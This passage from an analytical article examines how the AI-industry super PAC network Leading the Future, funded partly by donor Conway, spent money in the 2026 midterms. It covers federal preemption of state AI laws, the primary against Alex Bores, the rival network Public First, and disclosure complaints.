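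## What Leading the Future did with its money

Conway's $500,000 went to Leading the Future, a network that spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The network mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win. It also spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and received a copy of the investors' letter that Conway signed.

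### One national law in place of state laws

Leading the Future wants Congress to set a single framework for AI that would preempt state laws. Josh Vlasto, who runs the group with Zac Moffatt, said its candidates would "pass a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI", according to Axios' *Scoop*. The group supported a White House attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*.

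The case for preemption is fairly strong in principle. A model released online reaches every state at once, so its developer must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or comply with up to fifty different sets. Legislators in Albany or Sacramento can end up setting rules for people who never voted for them. The federal government also knows far more than any state about weapons and foreign cyberattacks, which are among the harms frontier safety bills address. But for frontier models, differing state laws are less of a problem than the industry suggests, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. Illinois's audit requirement is the main departure so far.

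Opponents worry that Congress would remove the state laws and put little in their place. Bleeding the Future, a campaign to get politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, claims that the group's donors tried to ban all state AI laws, including ones that protect children from sexual abuse. That is a hostile description of what some donors lobbied for, and it doesn't show what Leading the Future would accept in a federal bill. Opponents can also point out that states learn from each other, as New York did from California, while Congress is deadlocked.

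The disagreement is about what the national law would contain. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and at its launch the group endorsed "sensible guardrails" (SiliconANGLE). Almost anyone could agree with either phrase. Preempting the state laws would do the public little harm if the federal law required the same safety frameworks and incident reports as California and New York, but if it required nothing, the public would lose the only binding rules of this kind in the United States.

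After the election the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes. An ordinary bill to preempt state AI laws also needs 60. Allies in Congress help the industry block a strict federal law, but a deadlock leaves the state laws in force, so the group needs enough support in both parties to pass a preemption bill.

### Safe seats, both parties and few mentions of AI

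Leading the Future's network spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The group thought it could do more in primaries to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. Primary voters often know little about the candidates, so advertising can make more difference than in the general election.

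In Illinois, Leading the Future spent more than $1 million helping Melissa Bean, a Democrat, beat several candidates to her left. In Texas, it spent $1.4 million on four Republicans, all of whom won their primaries or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It also backed candidates who were already likely to win, including Kevin Hern, the favourite for the Republican Senate nomination in Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Spending on a frontrunner probably won't change the result, but it may earn a future senator's goodwill.

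In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future's main super PAC gave $10 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The four major AI super PACs together had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans, according to a New York Times count quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. That difference isn't evidence that Leading the Future preferred Democrats, because the count includes Public First, a rival network that favours stricter AI rules and spent more than $13 million on Bores alone.

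The network's ads often had little to do with AI. American Mission ran an ad calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican and one of the first two candidates the network advertised about, a "Trump conservative". The ad did not mention AI directly but included a line about "promoting American technology investment", according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The group had good reason to avoid the subject, since 80% of adults in a Gallup poll that Gold cites wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

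Many interest groups advertise on whatever issues will move voters, as Fairshake did on behalf of the crypto industry. This makes it hard for voters to judge what a sponsor wants, particularly when the sponsor is named "American Mission". It also means that a win for one of these candidates doesn't show what the public thinks about AI policy.

The politicians Leading the Future supported did not always agree with it. Think Big spent $292,419 on ads for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat who had called the White House's preemption effort "outrageous". Her office first told Transformer that she hadn't sought the endorsement. After Transformer contacted Leading the Future, her statement went through several revisions and became much friendlier to the group. She eventually asked for federal rules, but on the grounds that workers and consumers needed protection. In Florida, the network spent over $2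 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation (NDTV Profit).

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future announced Bores as its first target in November 2025. He was running for a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan, whose longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" at the time, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). The group wanted to make an example of him, much as Fairshake had done with Sherrod Brown, to deter other politicians from writing AI laws. As of the June primary, he was the only candidate the group had opposed.

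Public First supported him in the race. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the network to counter Leading the Future. The AI company Anthropic has given millions to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that the money not go to elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter, according to Axios. The original donors of that money are not public, so Public First has the same transparency problem that critics see in Leading the Future's nonprofit.

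*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores. Most of that money supported him, though people sometimes take the total as the amount the industry spent to beat him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives a breakdown that also covers spending from outside the two networks.

| Spender | Side | Amount |
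|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Public First, through Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen of Ripple | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and safety advocates | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

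About $13 million is a better figure for Public First's direct spending on the race than the $15 million NDTV Profit reports. The higher figure would leave only $6.3 million of Sledge's total for Leading the Future, but Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports, based on FEC records, that Think Big alone spent over $8 million.

Leading the Future ran ads attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with military and immigration contracts, for taking donations from its employees, and for getting support from rival PACs. The ads are open to an obvious charge of hypocrisy, because Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's announced backers, co-founded Palantir, and Leading the Future is itself a super PAC. The reasons the ads gave voters to reject Bores also had little to do with why the group was spending the money. Still, Manhattan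 Democrats might reasonably have cared that he had worked at Palantir.

OpenAI employees pressed the company over its links to Leading the Future, and on 1 June it published a post distancing itself from the group. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who had advised on setting up the group, said the company wasn't "so much into the tactics", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

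Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but there are reasons to doubt that its money decided the race. Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Bloomberg spent more helping Lasher than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores, and the groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

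Bores also did better after the attacks started than before. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind. In the May polls the gap was four points or less, and some had him ahead. The attacks brought him national coverage and provoked much of the spending on his behalf, so the group may have helped make him a serious opponent.

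It's also possible that the ads worked. Persuading two voters in every hundred to switch from Bores to Lasher would account for the whole margin. Nobody has published evidence that could separate the two effects, such as a comparison of similar voters who did and didn't receive the group's mail. My guess is that the campaign as a whole, including the backlash it caused, made little difference to who won.

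The spending had mixed results as a warning to other politicians. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI networks "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He also supported a national moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future didn't claim a triumph in its statement on the result.

### Brockman's withdrawal and the general election

Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they did not give the second half. In a message to OpenAI staff on 11 June, Greg Brockman wrote that the couple "have no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. NDTV Profit links his withdrawal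 to the staff's anger after the Bores race, but he sent the message before the votes were in.

The network held on to most of its money during the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Sledge found that only 5% of the two AI networks' combined direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI. They may also have been saving money for later. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and politicians have more reason to fear a group that still has plenty to spend.

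Sledge also reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center had made a similar complaint in May. Super PACs don't usually have to list every subcontractor their vendors hire, so the complaint depends on whether these companies did real work or only passed the money to the firms that made and placed the ads. If they only passed it on, the public can't tell who did the work or what it cost. The FEC isn't known to have ruled on the allegation, and Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

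The network made one large late effort, in support of Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and Building the Future put $4.8 million into her race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. She lost. American Mission had also spent over $500,000 each to support two other Republicans who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

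NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates the network backed had won, with two races still uncalled. This win rate shows very little about the group's influence. If each candidate had a 90% chance of winning without help, about 43 of the 48 would be expected to win. Public First reported spending more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Its lower win rate doesn't prove it was less effective, because the two groups chose different races.

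The $54 million total is provisional. Primary spending of $27.38 million and general election spending of $7.4 million account for all but about $19 million of it. Ads in the last week, state races and running costs could account for much of the rest, but the committees' post-election FEC reports, due in December, should give a firmer answer.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won his House race. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio. He had lost to Fairshake's candidate in 2024, after Conway angrily broke with that group. Leading the Future isn't known to have opposed either man.

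### How far the choices were Conway's

Leading the Future says that Moffatt and Vlasto alone decide which candidates to support or oppose. But Nathan Leamer, who runs its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Both accounts could be true, since the two can listen to donors and still make the final decision. Leamer didn't name Conway, who gave as an individual and supplied less than 1% of the money. There is no public evidence that Conway chose, approved or vetoed any race.

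The organisers said at the launch that the group favoured national AI rules and planned to oppose politicians it considered hostile, so it is fair to infer that Conway was willing to fund such a group in 2025. That doesn't show what he thought of Bores. Conway gave his $500,000 in October, the month before the group named Bores as its target, so he may not have known the target when he gave. Think Big spent about a third of everything it raised on the attack, very likely including his donation. His signature on the RAISE Act letter makes it plausible that he wanted Bores to lose, but the signatories had asked for changes to a bill, which is very different from trying to end its sponsor's career.

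Conway stepped back from Leading the Future in mid-October 2026, and his spokesperson said he would give it no more money, according to NDTV Profit, which describes him as the group's only named Democratic funder. He also launched a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

NDTV Profit doesn't report Conway's reason. He may have disliked the Bores campaign, but he waited almost four months after the primary to say anything. The new project suggests he was more worried about his party. In September the group had announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in four states. At the end of that month Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires. Conway had quit Fairshake within days of a similar announcement about a Senate race. If the same thing bothered him this time, he was objecting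 to the group's support for Republicans and may still agree with it about AI.
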